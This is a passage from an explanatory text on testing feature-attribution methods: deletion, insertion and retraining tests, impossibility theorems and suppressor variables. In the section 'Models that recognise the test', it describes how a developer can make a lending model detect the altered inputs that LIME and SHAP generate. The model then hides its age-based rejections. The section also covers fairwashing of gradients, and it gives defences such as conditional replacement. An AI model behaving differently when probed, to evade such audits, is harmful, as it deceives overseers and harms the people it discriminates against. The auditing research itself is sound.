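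A deletion test replaces the top-ranked features first, and if the scores are good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the top-ranked ones first. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies both tests to 30 series of sales data, and the scores beat random order in both (p < 0.001 for deletion and p < 0.01 for insertion). But random order is easy to beat, so passing shows only that the scores contain some information about the model, not that they are accurate.

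The test is also partly circular, because the analyst has to choose what replaces the deleted features. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that scores computed by setting features to zero should in theory get the best possible result on a deletion test that measures the change in prediction, because they measure that change directly.

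The three-feature example shows the problem on the day when all the features equal 1 and the model predicts 3. Marginal replacement ranks water temperature first, then nutrients, then air temperature. Conditional replacement puts nutrients ahead of water. These are the average outputs in a deletion test, where lower is better:

| Ranking | Test with marginal replacement | Test with conditional replacement |
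|---|---|---|
| Water, nutrients, air (from marginal scores) | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Nutrients, water, air (from conditional scores) | 1.25 | 1.65 |

Each ranking wins the test that uses its own replacement.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ran deletion tests on 100 photographs with 40 set-ups, which differed in the network, the number of patches and the filling for deleted patches. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the same few explanation methods. They produced 23 rankings when the least important patches were deleted first, a test in which a good method keeps the output high for as long as possible. A researcher could therefore make a favourite method look best by choosing the right set-up.

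Their remedy is to run the test twice, deleting the most important patches first and then the least important first, and to subtract the first average output from the second. Suppose that deleting patches in random order gives an average class probability of 0.2. A perfect method can lower this by at most 0.2 when the most important patches go first, and raise it by at most 0.8 when the least important go first. The two limits always add up to 1, so the combined measure has the same maximum for every filling. With this measure, the 40 set-ups produced 7 different rankings, which disagreed only about the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

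The combined measure also removes the contradiction in the three-feature example. The ranking with water first scores higher with both marginal replacement (1.0 against 0.5) and conditional replacement (0.2 against 0.1). But scoring higher in both cases doesn't necessarily make it the right ranking for the analyst's purpose. Someone who wants to know what the prediction would lose without each measurement should still rank nutrients first on this day, because air temperature can largely substitute for water temperature.

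In the final comparison by Blücher and colleagues, Shapley values scored 0.47 when they used the same filling as the test and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. Matching the filling helped, but Shapley values ranked first even with the worst mismatch, since the best other method scored 0.35.

No version of the test has become standard. In a breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which of the top two methods ranked first depended on the replacement. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) specifies three replacements in advance and includes random and reversed rankings as controls. This is a sensible minimum because it lets readers see whether a result depends on one choice.

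### Retraining after deletion

Deleting inputs may lower a model's accuracy because information is lost or because the altered inputs look unnatural. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these causes with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. They took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of better scores.

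When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop therefore came from being tested on photographs unlike those it was trained on.

On this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than random choice at finding informative pixels. SmoothGrad's average of noisy gradients did worse than a single gradient. But squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random, probably because positive and negative gradients cancel in a plain average.

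ROAR measures how much predictive information the data lose when features are removed, so it favours scores that resemble those from refitting. In the three-feature example, it would favour rankings that put water temperature first. If the correlation between the two temperatures were 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would favour rankings that put nutrients first, even though the original model would still use water temperature exactly as before. Sara Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that if several features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

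The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer. If the scores mark the outline of a bird, a new network can learn to recognise bird-shaped holes, which makes accurate scores look poor. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* introduced a variant called ROAD, for "remove and debias", which fills in the deleted pixels to make the hole harder to see and doesn't require retraining.

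In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a weakness in both tests. Blurring a finished importance map can't add any information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Maps that highlight solid blocks score better because, when deleted pixels are scattered, the pixels around them still show what was there. When they randomly deleted half of each photograph in a set of bird pictures, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed a single rectangle. Random blocks are therefore a fairer control than random pixels.

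### Models that recognise the test

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can hide a model's use of a forbidden feature from LIME and SHAP. The developer adds a detector that recognises altered inputs. The model then uses the forbidden feature on realistic inputs and a harmless rule on altered ones.

Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone over 60, but uses only income when an applicant's details are inconsistent, such as an age of 25 with a 30-year work history. Most of the altered copies that LIME makes of an applicant have inconsistent details. The model therefore uses only income for most of them, and age looks unimportant.

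Shuffling a single column is harder to fool in this way because it compares the altered row with the real one, where the model still uses age. But whenever shuffling a column makes the row implausible, it also triggers the income rule, so several features get high scores and the analyst can't tell which one matters.

Conditional replacement is a better defence because the altered rows look like real applicants, so the model keeps applying the forbidden rule and its outputs change with age. This only works if the replacement values are realistic enough, which the analyst can check by training a classifier to distinguish altered rows from real ones. If that classifier succeeds, the developer's detector could too. If the data also contain the date of birth, conditional replacement puts the same age back and the score is zero, so the analyst has to replace both columns together.

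Gradients have a similar weakness, which *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) examines. If two thermometers T1 and T2 always agree, the models 2T1 and 102T1 − 100T2 make the same predictions on real data, but their gradients are (2, 0) and (102, −100). The paper proposes keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. Since the two readings always move together, both gradients then become (1, 1).

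### The impossibility theorems

Even for an honest model, an exact score may not answer the question the analyst has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, considered questions such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the model's output for a particular applicant. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

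- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a baseline distribution.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function and its own distribution.

Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal replacement have both properties. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and permutation importance are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

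The theorem concerns a continuous feature and a range around its current value. It assumes that the baseline distribution includes values outside this range, and that the model could behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the range and follow any simple piecewise linear function outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

Now take two ways the output could respond inside the range, such as rising or falling, and any rule for deciding between them from the scores. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest probability of being right for any model whose output rises, and specificity the same for any model whose output falls. Then

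sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case no rule beats guessing.

We can see why in a model with one feature, where completeness forces the score to equal the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 at the applicant's current income and rises with income nearby. The score is 0.2 if the average is 0.3, but −0.2 if the average is 0.7. Someone could therefore produce any score by changing the model at distant incomes, without affecting what happens near this applicant.

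This worst-case result doesn't show how often the scores are misleading in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

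Changing the input and running the model is a more reliable way to answer such questions. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the output changes by 0.01 or more anywhere in a range of length 0.05, and the model's slope never exceeds 1. Six evenly spaced runs can't miss such a change, because one of them must fall within 0.005 of the point where the change is largest, and the output in that run will have moved by at least 0.005. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a similar effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

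A local noise score is a direct query of this kind, so an analyst can use it to answer a specific question if the noise matches the changes they care about.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a different theorem. No ranking of correlated features can be faithful to every model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. For example, one model may rely more on the first of two thermometers, while an equally accurate model relies more on the second. A ranking that is right for each model has to change when retraining produces the other one, and keeping the ranking fixed means either getting one model wrong or leaving the thermometers tied.

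### Suppressor variables

A score can pass all of these checks and still mislead people about the data. Suppose one microphone records speech plus a background hum, X1 = S + D, and another records only the hum, X2 = D. The target is the speech S, and S and D are independent with variance 1. The model X1 − X2 recovers the speech exactly. Shuffling X2 makes the model subtract the wrong hum and gives X2 a score of 2, although the hum is independent of the speech.

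X2 is a suppressor variable, a feature that improves predictions without being related to the target itself. Most of the earlier scores also give it some importance:

| Score | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Total index | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shuffling | 4 | 2 |

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this a basic failure. They argue that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the target, and they list permutation importance, Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that break this rule. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) presents a benchmark based on the same definition of importance, and many popular methods did poorly on it.

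One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model might use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age could wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor, or reject a sound model because they know age is irrelevant to the disease. Deletion tests wouldn't reveal the mistake, because removing age makes the predictions worse.

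The reply is that these scores measure a feature's use in prediction, not its association with the target. Reyero Lobo and colleagues require a score of zero only if a feature adds nothing to what the others reveal. X2 adds a great deal, since the best possible model has a squared error of 0 with it and 0.5 without it. Haufe and colleagues say that most existing methods aim to identify the features a model uses, but consider this insufficient for the purposes people have in mind.

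Their criticism is right about scientific claims, because a high permutation score is not evidence that age is related to the disease. But their rule is too strict as a general requirement. In the earlier example with two coin tosses, each feature is independent of the target, so under the rule neither could be given any importance, even though together they determine the target completely.

Their preferred alternative, called Pattern, relates the output of a linear model to each feature separately. It gives the hum a score of zero, as they want. But in the three-feature example, its scores are proportional to 2, 1 and 1.6, so air temperature, which the model ignores, ranks above nutrients.

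The distinction matters most in audits for discrimination. If sex gets a high importance score in a hiring model, the model may be favouring one sex, or it may be using the column to correct a bias in another feature, such as a test on which men and women with the same ability score differently. Shuffling can't distinguish the two. The auditor can learn more by comparing the model's outputs for men and women on the unshuffled data. In the microphone example, this comparison would show that the output doesn't vary with the hum.
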